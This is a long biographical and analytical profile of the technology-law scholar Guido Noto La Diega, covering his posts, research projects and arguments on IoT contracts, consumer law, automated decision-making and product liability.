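# Guido Noto La Diega: career, writings and policy work in technology law

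## Who is Guido Noto La Diega, and what posts have they held?

Guido Noto La Diega is a Sicilian-born legal scholar who works on the law of new technologies, especially connected devices, artificial intelligence (AI), data protection, consumer contracts and intellectual property. They are Professor of Law, Technology and Innovation at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, where they also lead the master's programme (LLM/MSc) of the same name. They moved there from the University of Stirling in 2024. The Principal appointed them directly through the university's Global Talent Acquisition Programme, according to their Strathclyde staff profile, *Professor Guido Noto La Diega*. The law school's staff list, *Our People*, still showed them as Professor in July 2026.

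Much of their work concerns the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday objects such as thermostats, cars and watches that carry software and exchange data over a network. A shop sells a smart thermostat as a good, but many of its functions last only as long as a company maintains the software and runs the servers. That company can often change or switch off functions after the sale. Consumer statutes that assume a one-off purchase and treat goods and services separately are hard to apply to such products.

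Most of the dates below come from profiles that Noto La Diega supplied to universities, publishers and conference organisers, so agreement between two profiles is not independent confirmation. The doctoral thesis, university repositories and the Scottish legal press confirm several of the main career steps.

### Palermo and the doctorate

Noto La Diega earned a law degree from the University of Palermo in 2010. The fullest dated record of the years around it is *Guido Noto La Diega*, a contributor page published by LexisNexis, the legal publisher. They trained at a law firm, Studio Legale Perrino & Associati, from 2010 to 2013. In 2013 they qualified as an *avvocato*, the Italian title for a lawyer admitted to the bar, and practised briefly at the same firm. They then worked as a trainee notary in 2014. From 2017 to 2019 they were "of counsel", an outside adviser attached to a firm, at Damiani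 & Damiani International. They still hold the *avvocato* qualification but do not currently practise.

During the same years they assisted the chairs of copyright and civil law at Palermo and worked on a doctorate in private law, which they completed in 2014. Private law governs relations between private parties, and includes contract, property and liability for harm. One conference biography, CYBERSEC Forum's *Guido Noto La Diega* (2017), gives the subject of the doctorate as intellectual property, but the title page of the thesis confirms that it was private law and lists Luca Nivarra as supervisor.

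The slip is easy to understand because the thesis is about intellectual property (IP). IP consists of exclusive rights over intangible things. The main rights are copyright, patents, trade marks and designs, and lawyers usually treat trade secrets alongside them. In *Il paradigma proprietario e l'appropriazione dell'immateriale* ("The property paradigm and the appropriation of the immaterial"), Noto La Diega asked whether these rights are a kind of property at all. The answer affects how freely legislators can limit them. If copyright is property in the way that a house is, any limit on it, such as a freedom to make private copies, tends to look like an intrusion that needs special justification.

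The thesis starts with authors in antiquity, follows the passage from privileges to rights, and discusses Kant, Fichte and Hegel before turning to European Union law. In its introduction, Noto La Diega agreed with the twentieth-century Italian jurist Tullio Ascarelli that lawyers should not look for eternal essences. But they added that some features of a right stay constant through history because these belong to its structure. A bold court may apply the rules on possession to an intangible good, for example, but the nature of the object still makes this a fiction. They also asked why scholars should study structure when legislators and judges so often ignore it. They answered that scholars should organise what parliaments and courts produce into a system, rather than just record it, because without coherence nobody's dealings are secure.

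The Treaty of Lisbon revived an old debate over whether intellectual property (IP) is ordinary property, because it gave the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights the same legal force as the EU treaties. Article 17 of the Charter protects property, and its second paragraph adds in one short sentence that IP is protected too. This placement supports the view that IP is ordinary property. Noto La Diega (2013) set out the case against that view in *Gli IPRs nella terza fase dell'era digitale*, a paper for a meeting of Italian doctoral students in private law. The drafters' official explanations call IP "one aspect of property" but extend the guarantees of ownership to it only "as appropriate", a phrase Noto La Diega found vague. Older human rights texts also support the case against, since the Universal Declaration protects authors' interests among its provisions on culture, separately from its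 article on property.

The paper also draws on Roman law. Roman jurists classed ownership as a corporeal thing because they identified the right with the object a person could call "mine". Ownership therefore presupposes a material thing and a close tie between that thing and a person, and Noto La Diega thinks both requirements make it a poor model for rights over software or music. However, the Charter's wording allows the opposite reading, and a defender of the property view could answer that modern ownership has long since moved away from its Roman form. The paper's main example is cloud computing, the storage and processing of data on remote computers accessed over the internet. Someone who keeps files on a provider's servers holds no physical object, and what they can do with those files depends largely on a contract.

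The last chapter of the thesis makes the same shift, covering software, open-source licences, open hardware, file sharing, social networks and streaming, with the longest part on the cloud. Its title is a play on new wine in old barrels. Noto La Diega did part of the research during a semester at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. In a footnote, they in effect credit the stay for one source, a French doctoral dissertation they read in the institute's library.

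### London: from the cloud to connected things

In 2014 Noto La Diega moved to the United Kingdom for a postdoctoral post at Queen Mary University of London, which they held until 2016. They worked in the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre, run jointly by commercial lawyers at Queen Mary and computer scientists at the University of Cambridge. In *Launch of the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre*, Queen Mary acknowledged "generous support from Microsoft" and said the centre would initially run for three years. Christopher Millard, a professor of privacy and information law, led it with the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft. One of the first problems it took up was whether anyone could, or should, build a cloud confined to a single jurisdiction, such as an "EU-cloud". The centre brought lawyers and computer scientists together because the answer depends on network design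 as much as on the rules for sending data abroad.

The funding matters because Microsoft sells cloud services and has an interest in how the law treats them. It also supported Noto La Diega's own research, according to *Guido Noto La Diega*, a profile in the Italian law journal Diritto Mercato Tecnologia. Still, the work from those years does not seem written to argue the suppliers' case. One 2015 study set out to identify the main dangers that IoT contracts pose to customers.

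The University of Palermo's repository list, *Guido Noto La Diega*, shows how Noto La Diega's subjects changed almost year by year. The 2013 articles are about copyright in computer programs, after the EU's Court of Justice had refused protection to a program's functionality, its programming language and the format of its data files. The 2014 entries include a long essay that tries to piece together the scattered rules on cloud computing, work on service robots, and a first presentation on privacy in the IoT. In 2015 Noto La Diega prepared a talk for the Microsoft centre that defined a "thing" for the purposes of the IoT, explained how the IoT relates to the cloud, and proposed studying both in electronic health care. The two topics are closely related because connected devices commonly send their data to cloud services.

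The 2015 study of IoT contracts also covered product liability, a producer's duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product. Under EU law, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was at fault. With a connected device, it is hard to say what the product is. If a smart lock fails because of a bad update, the metal and the circuits may still work perfectly. Noto La Diega expected the IoT to change the notion of a product and so revive product liability, which would then cover software and services as well as hardware. This was their opinion about where the law was heading, and the point was far from settled at the time.

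In 2016, between the London post and a permanent one, they held several short positions. They were a paid intern at CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, and ran the intellectual property module at Buckinghamshire New University. LexisNexis also lists an assistant professorship in international IP law at Robert Kennedy College that year.

### Northumbria and Stirling

Later in 2016, Noto La Diega took up their first permanent lectureship, at Northumbria University in Newcastle. They became a senior lecturer in 2018 and co-founded the university's internet research group, NINSO. The university's repository page, *Items where Author is "Noto La Diega, Guido"*, lists 28 items. Many are about connected objects, including an article with Ian Walden on the contracts behind the Nest thermostat, others on software patents for the IoT in Europe, the United States and India, and one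 on trade marks. The list also includes two articles on Uber's dealings with its customers, a critique of the EU's strategy on robotics and AI, and a 2019 study of AI and databases. Noto La Diega also wrote about how courts recognise same-sex marriages and adoptions from abroad, a subject closer to traditional private law.

Noto La Diega worked more on data protection in these years, while the law was changing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations may collect and use information about people; the UK has kept it in amended form. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The usual example is a loan refused by a computer with no human involved. In 2018 Noto La Diega published "Against the dehumanisation of decision-making", which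 treats algorithmic decisions as a matter of intellectual property and freedom of information as well as data protection. The doctoral subject was relevant here because a person who wants to know why a program turned them down may find that the program is someone else's intellectual property.

Noto La Diega probably left Northumbria in 2020, when they joined the University of Stirling as an associate professor specialising in intellectual property and privacy law. The University of Strathclyde dates the move to Scotland to that year. LexisNexis ends the Northumbria post in 2019 in a list of positions, but the text above the list dates the next promotion to 2020. The Nexa Center for Internet and Society's *Guido Noto La Diega*, from a research centre in Turin where they are a fellow, describes them as teaching media law and IP law at Stirling and chairing a committee on equality and diversity.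 By spring 2021 they were also deputy director of the undergraduate law programmes, according to EasyChair's *Guido Noto La Diega* (2021), a biography for a conference on regulation in times of crisis.

Press coverage confirms some of Noto La Diega's career at Stirling. Scottish Legal News' *New legal network to tackle academic and professional silos* reported that Noto La Diega, then an associate professor, had won funding from the Royal Society of Edinburgh to start SCOTLIN, a network for academics, the legal professions and civil society. In 2022 they published a book, *Internet of Things and the Law*. They were promoted to full professor in 2023 and, as Scottish Legal News' *Professor Guido Noto La Diega made first chair of IP and technology* reported, became Stirling's first Chair of Intellectual Property and Technology Law. In British usage a chair is a full professorship, here in a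 named subject. In their comments on the appointment, they spoke mainly about ChatGPT, the spread of AI and the Just AI Lab, of which they were the first director, and said little about intellectual property.

### Strathclyde and visiting posts

When Noto La Diega moved to Strathclyde a year later, the title of their chair changed again and no longer mentioned intellectual property, but they still write about the subject. Their 2025 publications include encyclopaedia entries on "idea" and "publishing contract", topics that fit their interests as a doctoral student in 2013. They also published an entry on privacy law and the IoT that year, and a co-written article on consumer law for devices that people wear or carry inside their bodies. Their description of their aims has changed slightly too. In a 2021 conference biography they wanted the law to steer technology in an "anthropocentric",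 or human-centred, direction, while their current Strathclyde profile describes the direction as "socially just, inclusive, and sustainable".

Noto La Diega was Martin-Flynn Global Law Professor at the University of Connecticut from 2022 to 2025, according to the University of Strathclyde's *University of Connecticut*. *Guido Noto La Diega*, a profile by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, also lists visits to universities in Trento, Macerata and Novosibirsk and to Estácio de Sá in Brazil. More recently, they returned to Palermo for a research visit in 2024 and made research visits to Helsinki and Edinburgh Napier in 2025.

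## Which research groups and projects have they led or joined?

Noto La Diega has helped set up a research group at each university where they have held a permanent post. For several years they also ran Ital-IoT, a separate centre for research on connected devices. Their largest project is a British-German study of consumer law and connected products, with a budget of about half a million pounds.

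### The research groups

Noto La Diega was president of Ital-IoT in 2017, when CYBERSEC Forum described it as the first multidisciplinary research centre on the IoT. EasyChair listed them as its director in 2021. Both sources are speaker biographies, and there is little other public information about the centre's staff, funding or publications. Their current Strathclyde profile does not list it among their affiliations, so it has probably closed.

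At Northumbria, Noto La Diega led NINSO, the Northumbria Internet and Society Research Group, with the social scientist Massimo Ragnedda. The group probably began between late 2016 and early 2018. Northumbria University's *Information Rights* gives no founding date, but it lists an article from 2017 and describes the Data Protection Act 1998, which Parliament replaced in May 2018, as current law. NINSO built on an older group that ran courses and consultancy to help organisations comply with data protection and freedom of information law. It also submitted evidence to Parliament. Noto La Diega no longer leads NINSO, and it is unclear whether the group still meets.

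Noto La Diega led SCOTLIN, the Scottish Law and Innovation Network, with Rossana Ducato of the University of Aberdeen and Martin Kretschmer of the University of Glasgow. The Royal Society of Edinburgh gave the network £19,969.93, according to the University of Stirling's *The Scottish Law and Innovation Network*. The applicants argued that nobody coordinated Scotland's several strong centres for law and technology.

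The network launched online on 31 March 2021. CREATe's *Royal Society of Edinburgh Network launch* (2021) set out plans for a website, a monthly newsletter, a talk every two months, and a symposium on whether Scotland could develop its own information law after Brexit. The first scheduled talks covered subjects such as joint authorship in copyright and personalised prices online. The annual conferences were held later than planned, in Stirling in April 2022 and in Aberdeen in March 2023. The University of Aberdeen's *Legal academics from around the world gather in Aberdeen* reported that about 30 scholars attended the second, with papers ranging from autonomous ships to safety standards for robots. The grant ended that year. The University of Dundee's *Artificial Intelligence and Scots Law* lists SCOTLIN among Noto La Diega's past roles but names another academic as a current member, so the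 network may survive in some form.

By 2023, Noto La Diega had co-founded the Just AI Lab at Stirling. It is unclear who the other founders were, who funded it, or whether it continued after Noto La Diega moved to Strathclyde.

On 11 December 2024, Noto La Diega and Esperanza Miyake, a humanities scholar, launched a forum at the University of Strathclyde for colleagues who worked on AI or wanted to start, according to the university's *Socially Progressive AI Forum*. By 2026 they were leading a Socially Progressive AI Lab, which seems to have grown out of the forum. The lab has over 90 members, according to the university's *Socially Progressive AI Lab (SPAI-Lab)*, and Scotland's AI strategy for 2026 to 2031 presented it as one of four examples of world-leading AI research. Its members bring their own grants. In one project, Noto La Diega is working with landlords, tenants and Glasgow City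 Council on rules for smart sensors in social housing.

Noto La Diega (2026) explained the purpose of the lab in *AI (f)or social progress?*. They argued that engineers had set the agenda for AI research at Strathclyde and that ethics came in late, so the humanities should lead. They also argued that correcting a biased algorithm leaves the inequality behind it in place, and that governments use AI as a cheap substitute for a well-funded welfare state. To rebut the claim that an AI therapist is better than no therapist, they cited a study in which a conversation with a random person helped people more than a chatbot did. The study is weaker evidence than they suggest, because it answers the claim only where somebody is available to talk.

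### The smart consumer law project

The project "From Smart Technologies to Smart Consumer Laws" ran from April 2022 to December 2025, according to the University of Strathclyde. Noto La Diega led the British side with Christian Twigg-Flesner of the University of Warwick. Christoph Busch of Osnabrück and Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider of Bonn led the German side; Specht-Riemenschneider has since become Germany's federal data protection commissioner. Each side studied its own country's law. According to the University of Bonn, this was the only law project among the 19 that the funders chose in that round.

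The UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) and the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded the project. The AHRC awarded Stirling £284,210.40, according to the University of Stirling's *From Smart Technologies to Smart Consumer Law*, and German money presumably makes up most of the rest of the half million. The case for the project was that lawmakers and scholars had concentrated on privacy, cybersecurity and competition in the IoT and mostly overlooked consumer law.

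The team studied smart homes, wearables and connected cars under four themes: things sold as services, bricking, liability when devices interact, and personalised products and prices. Bricking means disabling or downgrading a connected device remotely, or letting it fail by ending its software support. Nest did this to its Revolv smart home hub in 2016, and Spotify did it to Car Thing, a music player for cars, in 2024. Spotify advised customers to dispose of the device as electronic waste, according to iFixit's *Companies Keep Bricking Products. Who Will Hold Them Accountable?*. iFixit sells repair parts and campaigns for repairable products, so it has a stake in the subject.

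A smart lock shows how the themes fit together. Suppose someone buys one from a shop and opens it with an app. After three years, the maker stops updating the software. A fault then appears that nobody repairs, and the lock stops responding.

The buyer's best claim is probably against the shop, even though only the maker can repair the software. Like the smart thermostat, the lock is part good and part service. Under the EU's 2019 directive on the sale of goods, which Germany applies, the seller must ensure that buyers receive the updates needed to keep a product in line with the contract and the law. This duty lasts as long as a buyer can reasonably expect, and most people expect a lock to last much longer than three years. The UK left the EU before these rules took effect and does not place an equivalent general duty on sellers. A British buyer would have to argue, under the Consumer Rights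 Act 2015, that a lock with so little support was not of satisfactory quality when the shop supplied it.

The terms that the buyer accepted with the app may give the maker a right to end support. In a chapter of their 2022 book, Noto La Diega asked whether the law on unfair terms and consumer sales can deal with this kind of bricking. A court can refuse to enforce an unfair clause against the buyer, but that does not oblige the maker to write another update. The buyer could win on that point and still have a lock that doesn't work.

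If the lock jams and injures someone trapped inside, that person can sue the maker under product liability law without having a contract with it. Lawyers long disputed whether the EU's 1985 directive covered downloaded software. Its 2024 replacement does, and a maker can be liable for failing to supply safety updates that were within its control. But the new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and they do not cover the cost of the lock itself. If a lock, a phone and a home hub come from three companies, the injured person may also struggle to show which of them failed.

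A record of when the door opens also shows when the buyer is at home. A company could use it for personalisation, such as timing an offer for a replacement or setting a price for that one customer. Consumer law commonly judges a practice by its effect on an "average consumer". In the DFG project description, *From Smart Technologies to Smart Consumer Laws*, the researchers asked what happens to this standard when companies can treat every buyer differently.

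### Cyborg consumers

The project's main article so far, *When the Internet Gets Under Our Skin* (Clubbs Coldron, Noto La Diega and colleagues, 2025), is about devices worn on or inside the body. Benjamin Clubbs Coldron, a researcher on the Stirling team, wrote the first draft and led the revisions, and Noto La Diega was one of five co-authors. The article uses "cyborg" to mean a consumer whose body or sense of self has become bound up with connected technology. Someone with a glucose-monitoring implant is literally a cyborg, and a person who understands their own day through smartwatch figures may be one in a looser sense. One watch wearer told the researchers that a high heart rate on the display suggested that they had been anxious that day.

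The paper uses the term "cyborg" very broadly. It accepts that not every smartwatch user becomes a cyborg, but later puts the number of cyborgs at over four billion, counting people who supply a constant stream of data and spend much of the day at screens. That category includes most internet users, so it adds little to "digital vulnerability", the existing idea that online design and profiling can make anyone easy to exploit. The paper's narrower point is stronger. A company that controls an implant can affect the body directly, and a patient may sensibly avoid a dispute with the company that keeps the implant running.

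They mainly criticise consumer law for dividing people into average consumers, whom it expects to be well informed and careful, and vulnerable ones. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive gives extra protection to identifiable groups who are vulnerable through infirmity, age or credulity. The authors think this misses vulnerability that comes from a situation. Their example is a car that detects through its cameras that the driver is hungry, then advertises a nearby place to eat on its screen. Hunger does not define a group, and the company has targeted one person at one moment. They concede that such advertising may work less well than people fear, and they think courts could read "credulity" broadly enough to help.

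They see a related weakness in rules that rely heavily on giving people clear information, such as unfair terms law and the GDPR. Consumers tend to agree to requests automatically and can rarely negotiate. Terms are even harder to read on a device with a tiny screen or no screen.

They criticised the draft EU AI Act for banning only "subliminal" manipulation. The final Act also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, which addresses part of their objection. In the UK, a bill they discussed became law in 2024 as the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which lets courts take account of the circumstances that make a consumer vulnerable.

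The authors suggest that courts consider what is fair to the actual consumer in their circumstances, rather than to an average consumer, and then ask whether a restriction would disproportionately affect the company's ability to do business. They also propose duties to build security into hardware and software, a ban on business models that depend on manipulation, and collective enforcement, since few people have the time or money to sue alone. More speculatively, they suggest that consumers might bargain over contracts collectively or through AI assistants.

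The individual test would be hard to apply. A company that sells a million watches cannot easily know what is fair to each wearer, and finding out would mean collecting more data about them. The authors acknowledge a different worry, that a broad idea of vulnerability could keep expanding and hold back innovation.

*Protecting Cyborg-Consumers in the Internet of Bodies* (Noto La Diega, Clubbs Coldron and colleagues, 2026) turned the article into more practical advice. It called for clear limits on bricking, security updates that do not depend on buying an upgrade, and products that keep their basic functions if a cloud service fails. The last rule might help the owner of the smart lock more than a legal claim would, because the door would still open.

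For the article, the team held only two focus groups, with 12 smartwatch users in Scotland and Germany, and interviewed only four people, three from the connected car industry and one from the smart home industry. They also read contracts and privacy notices from companies such as Tesla, Fitbit and Amazon. Because the focus groups were with smartwatch users, they bear mainly on the looser sense of "cyborg", while the most persuasive arguments concern implants.

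The project's full findings are not yet out. Wildy's *From Smart Technologies to Smart Consumer Law* lists the final book for publication by Hart Publishing in January 2027. According to Schweitzer's *From Smart Technologies to Smart Consumer Law*, Noto La Diega wrote the chapter on things sold as services with Busch and the one on bricking with five colleagues. The book also examines how German and British consumer law have grown apart since Brexit. When the researchers applied for funding, they had hoped the two would converge.

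### Other projects and affiliations

Noto La Diega also collaborates on a project about AI and Scots private law, led by Lorna Gillies of the University of Dundee and funded by the Royal Society of Edinburgh. Dundee lists the project as running from November 2024 to October 2026. Academics and the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn held workshops in 2025 on contract, property, copyright and delict (the Scots law of civil wrongs). They plan to publish the papers free of charge.

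Noto La Diega served on the ethics advisory board of MEGASKILLS, a European project that uses data from commercial video games to develop soft skills. The University of Strathclyde lists them as "principal investigator" for this work, but the same entry names researchers at the Spanish organisations Tecnalia and GeCon.es as the project's leaders.

As a fellow of the Nexa Center, Noto La Diega joined a study with the Italian telecoms company TIM on the law of service robots, according to the center. They are also a research associate at University College London's Centre for Blockchain Technologies and sit on the Scotland advisory council of the Open Rights Group.

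## What do their main books and articles argue?

Much of Noto La Diega's writing is about people who depend on a technology but cannot find out the terms on which it works. The terms for a smart thermostat are scattered across contracts, and those for an automated refusal of credit are in software that a company keeps secret. Noto La Diega usually looks first for existing law that could help, and in their 2022 book they consider what people can do when that law doesn't help.

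### The contracts behind a thermostat

In *Contracting for the 'Internet of Things'* (2016), Noto La Diega and Walden gathered the legal documents that a British buyer of one product, the Nest thermostat, would have to read to know their rights, and counted at least 13. These included terms of service for Nest's apps, a licence for the software inside the device, terms of sale and a warranty for the hardware, two privacy policies and a security policy. Further notices covered matters such as installation and open-source code.

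The authors then looked at the rest of the supply chain. Nest stored data with Amazon, used Google's analytics and worked with energy companies. The thermostat could also exchange data with other firms' cars, lights and locks, each with its own terms. Once those are included, they wrote, "a thousand contracts may apply" to what looks like one product. That number is rhetorical, and few households would connect so many devices, but the 13 documents applied to Nest alone.

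The documents also put the apps and software under California law and the sale under Irish law, although a single fault might involve both. Nest presented its terms of service as separate from the hardware, but a customer who rejected them had to disconnect the thermostat from its online account, and so lost much of what they had paid for. Under the software licence, the only remedy for customers who did not want updates was to stop using the product.

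Consent means little when customers who refuse are left with a worse thermostat. Nest's website privacy policy even treated supplying data as consent to its transfer to the United States. Noto La Diega and Walden suggested that a website could measure scrolling and time spent on a page, and disable the "I have read" button for anyone who could not have read the text. This would prevent obviously false confirmations, but a customer who read everything still could not negotiate.

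They also worried that a company might write tracking and profiling into the contract itself, because it does not need consent for processing that is necessary to perform a contract. The EU's Court of Justice later made that much harder in a 2023 case about Meta, when it held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the service the customer signed up for.

The authors found no clause that was obviously on the EU's list of terms that may be unfair, and they found most of the documents clear enough when read alone. But they thought it "at least arguable" that the whole set lacked transparency, because an average consumer could not work out how the documents depended on one another. Their evidence comes from one company's documents in 2015, although they noticed similar clauses elsewhere.

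### Uber and the missing counterparty

In *Uber law and awareness by design*, Noto La Diega (2015) used Uber as a case study of how online platforms treat consumers, and found that a "contractual quagmire" and a "corporate labyrinth" kept people from knowing their rights. A passenger believes that the contract is with the platform, while the platform disclaims responsibility and calls itself a mere intermediary, which Noto La Diega thought platforms seldom are. The paper proposed an app, also called Awareness by Design, to help consumers judge the legal quality of such contracts, though it would only have helped those willing to check it before using a platform.

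The article was soon cited in a case before the EU's Court of Justice, where an Advocate General gives the judges a reasoned opinion before they rule. Barcelona's taxi drivers had sued Uber's Spanish subsidiary, which replied that it only handled advertising and that a Dutch company, Uber BV, ran the app. Szpunar (2017), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, assumed that Uber BV was the operator and cited the article in support, alongside information from Uber itself. The Spanish court had supplied incomplete facts, so he also cited academic writings on how Uber works, listing the article first.

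Both citations support facts, not legal reasoning. Szpunar made his own case that Uber provided transport, noting that it set the fares, imposed conditions on drivers and cars, and could exclude drivers with poor ratings. He argued that a hotel on a booking site has a business without the site, but an Uber driver's activity exists only because of the platform. The Court reached the same result in December 2017. The ruling fits Noto La Diega's doubts about "mere intermediaries", but the case was about whether governments could require licences, not what a passenger could claim from Uber under the contract.

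### Ten arguments for human judges

In *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making* (2018), Noto La Diega moved from contracts to decisions about loans, jobs and prison sentences. They took the judge as the model of a decision-maker and gave ten reasons not to replace judges with algorithms. Two are meant to show that the replacement cannot work, and the other eight that it would be undesirable even if it could.

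The main argument against feasibility is that applying the law always involves interpretation, and interpretation always involves discretion. Noto La Diega, who has also written about same-sex relationships and the law, used the example of "poppers", a recreational drug traditionally used by men who have sex with men. Parliament's debates on the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 showed that it intended to ban poppers, and the Act's broad definition seemed to cover them. But the government's drug advisers decided that poppers fall outside the definition because they affect the nervous system only indirectly. Later in 2018 the Court of Appeal rejected that distinction in a case about laughing gas, which supports his argument because the same definition had now been interpreted in two ways.

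The other feasibility argument is now much less convincing. It relies on a 1980s book by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who argued that experts grasp a situation as a whole, which rule-following computers cannot do. Current AI systems learn from examples instead of hand-written rules and handle open-ended text. Noto La Diega acknowledged at the time that progress in AI might soon prove this part of the article wrong.

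They also discussed a 2016 program that predicted the outcome of human rights cases with 79% accuracy, and called the remaining 21% unacceptable. An error rate is hard to judge without a comparison to human judges, whom higher courts often overrule. Noto La Diega made a better objection, that the program worked from published judgments, in which a judge had already selected and framed the facts.

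The arguments about desirability are uneven. Noto La Diega thought that humans deserve more trust partly because they conform to the majority, and cited the psychologist Solomon Asch. But Asch's experiments showed that people will give a plainly wrong answer to agree with a group, which would be a flaw in a judge. Noto La Diega also argued that humans obey the law because they fear punishment and an algorithm cannot, though a court could still fine the company that runs the algorithm. Another argument relied on the "civilising force of hypocrisy", the tendency of people with an audience to give reasons instead of just pressing their own interests. An algorithm is under no such pressure.

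Their argument from pluralism is stronger. If engineers copied the best judge in the world and installed the copy in every court, any narrowness in that judge's outlook would affect every case, and minority views would disappear from the bench. Noto La Diega also made the related arguments that neutrality requires empathy, which they did not consider a bias, and that democracy is a concern because a few unaccountable companies employ many of the people who write software.

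The other two arguments are that algorithms absorb human bias and that they are opaque. Noto La Diega illustrated the opacity with the case of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man who could not examine the commercial program that had rated him a danger to the community. Noto La Diega presented the program's report as the reason for his six-year sentence. That overstates its role, because Wisconsin's Supreme Court found that the judge had independent grounds for the sentence.

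### Opening the algorithm

Noto La Diega distinguished three kinds of "black box". The technical one is the difficulty of tracing how a system such as a neural network reaches its result. The organisational one is the secrecy of private companies that have few duties to explain themselves. The legal one, the article's main contribution, is the IP rights and trade secrets that stop outsiders from examining a system even when they could understand it.

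As evidence, Noto La Diega counted 481,608 US patents whose text referred to algorithms, more than two-thirds of them issued in the previous ten years. This is weak support for a claim about secrecy, because a patent that mentions an algorithm may protect something else, and an inventor has to publish an invention to patent it. Trade secrets are the real obstacle, as he recognises elsewhere in the article.

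Noto La Diega then examined three legal routes past these barriers, one of them within IP law. The EU's Software Directive lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program to work out the ideas behind it, and voids contract terms that forbid this. Noto La Diega argued that the rule overrides Amazon's ban on reverse engineering its Alexa service. This argument goes too far, because the directive lets users decompile a program (reconstruct its source code) only for limited purposes. They acknowledged a more basic weakness in this route, which is that someone refused a loan rarely has a lawful copy of the bank's software to study.

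Freedom of information law works better against public bodies. In 2017 an administrative court in Rome ordered Italy's education ministry to give a teachers' union the source code of a program it used to transfer teachers between provinces. The ministry had offered a description of how the program worked instead, but the court held that only the code would let the union look for programming errors. Copyright did not justify withholding the code, provided that the union used it solely to defend its members.

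The same court said that programs of this kind were unsuitable for discretionary decisions, and Noto La Diega welcomed this as support for their own view. But in 2019 Italy's highest administrative court saw no reason in principle to exclude algorithms from discretionary decisions. It required that people be able to understand the algorithm and that an official be able to check and correct its result.

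The GDPR also applies to private companies, and it is the only one of the three routes that can stop an automated decision in advance. Noto La Diega read Article 22 as a general prohibition with exceptions, not just a right to object. They thought the prohibition should apply unless a human actually makes the final decision, and a clerk who approves whatever the computer proposes would not count. They distrusted the exception for explicit consent because a bank can make consent a condition of applying for a loan.

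Scholars were then arguing over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The phrase appears only in a recital, part of the non-binding preamble. Noto La Diega answered that recitals guide the interpretation of the binding articles, which require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Noto La Diega went further, arguing that a company must disclose the algorithm itself, with a plain-language explanation. An expert could then examine it for the person affected. If the algorithm was a trade secret, a court could forbid further disclosure.

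### What later law made of these arguments

The Court of Justice has since accepted much of this. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. It also held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee act on the score.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, came closer to the article's main concern. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Giving her a complex formula would not meet this requirement, because she could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her how the result would have changed if her data had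 been different.

Noto La Diega was therefore right about the explanation and that mathematics alone would not satisfy the law. But the Court did not require the company to give the customer the algorithm as well. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This weakens the legal black box considerably, although the customer's own expert may never see the disputed information.

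The exceptions to Article 22 remain contested. Noto La Diega argued that an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

The UK has moved further from Noto La Diega's position. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law and kept the general restriction mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Companies may now automate most other significant decisions if they tell people, let them respond and offer human review. In 2018 Noto La Diega warned that the EU might stop treating British data protection as adequate if the UK refused a general prohibition, but the Commission renewed its approval in December 2025.

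### *Internet of Things and the Law*

*Internet of Things and the Law* brings these subjects together under the idea of "rematerialisation". Legal scholars had spent decades studying dematerialisation, as paper, records and money turned into data. Rematerialisation is the opposite process, in which data, knowledge and power return to the physical world inside smart objects. Software licences once determined what people could do with a program on a computer, but a smart lock's licence can affect whether a door opens. Noto La Diega asks whether the law can steer this change in a socially just direction.

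The part on contracts extends the work on Nest. Among other things, it considers the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, which requires traders to give buyers certain information before a sale. This duty depends on having somewhere to put the information. Someone who orders washing powder by speaking to a machine has no page to read, and a long spoken list of terms would be no easier to absorb than a written one.

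The next chapter, "The Internet of Vulnerabilities", deals with the weaknesses of products and of the people who use them. It covers defective devices and personalised ones, a theme that Noto La Diega and colleagues later developed in their 2025 article on cyborg consumers. It also covers security. Noto La Diega had complained of "too much ethics, too little security" in the title of a 2017 article on the European strategy for robotics and AI. In a footnote to the 2018 article, they suggested that slogans such as "ethics by design" may come from a habit of treating machines like people.

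The case for more attention to security is clear for connected things because they act on the physical world. Noto La Diega and Walden pointed out that someone who hacks a car can cause a crash. They also described a Nest smoke alarm that people could silence by waving. Nest disabled the feature in 2014 because the alarm might mistake other movements for a wave and go off late in a fire. The EU has since legislated on security through its Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties on manufacturers begin in December 2027.

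Product liability shows most clearly how the law has changed since the book. The Nest warranty excluded software, even software sold with the device, and the 1985 directive left room to argue that someone else was responsible for it. Noto La Diega and Walden had concluded that the law should treat hardware, software, data and services as parts of one product. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) largely does this. It covers software, as well as digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. An online service that a thermostat needs for remote control would probably qualify.

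The directive also helps claimants with proof, which Noto La Diega and Walden had identified as a serious hurdle. They cited an English case in which a man could not show that his fridge-freezer had started a fire. Under the new rules, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be sound. Compensation extends to destroyed personal data, but not to discrimination or a breach of privacy.

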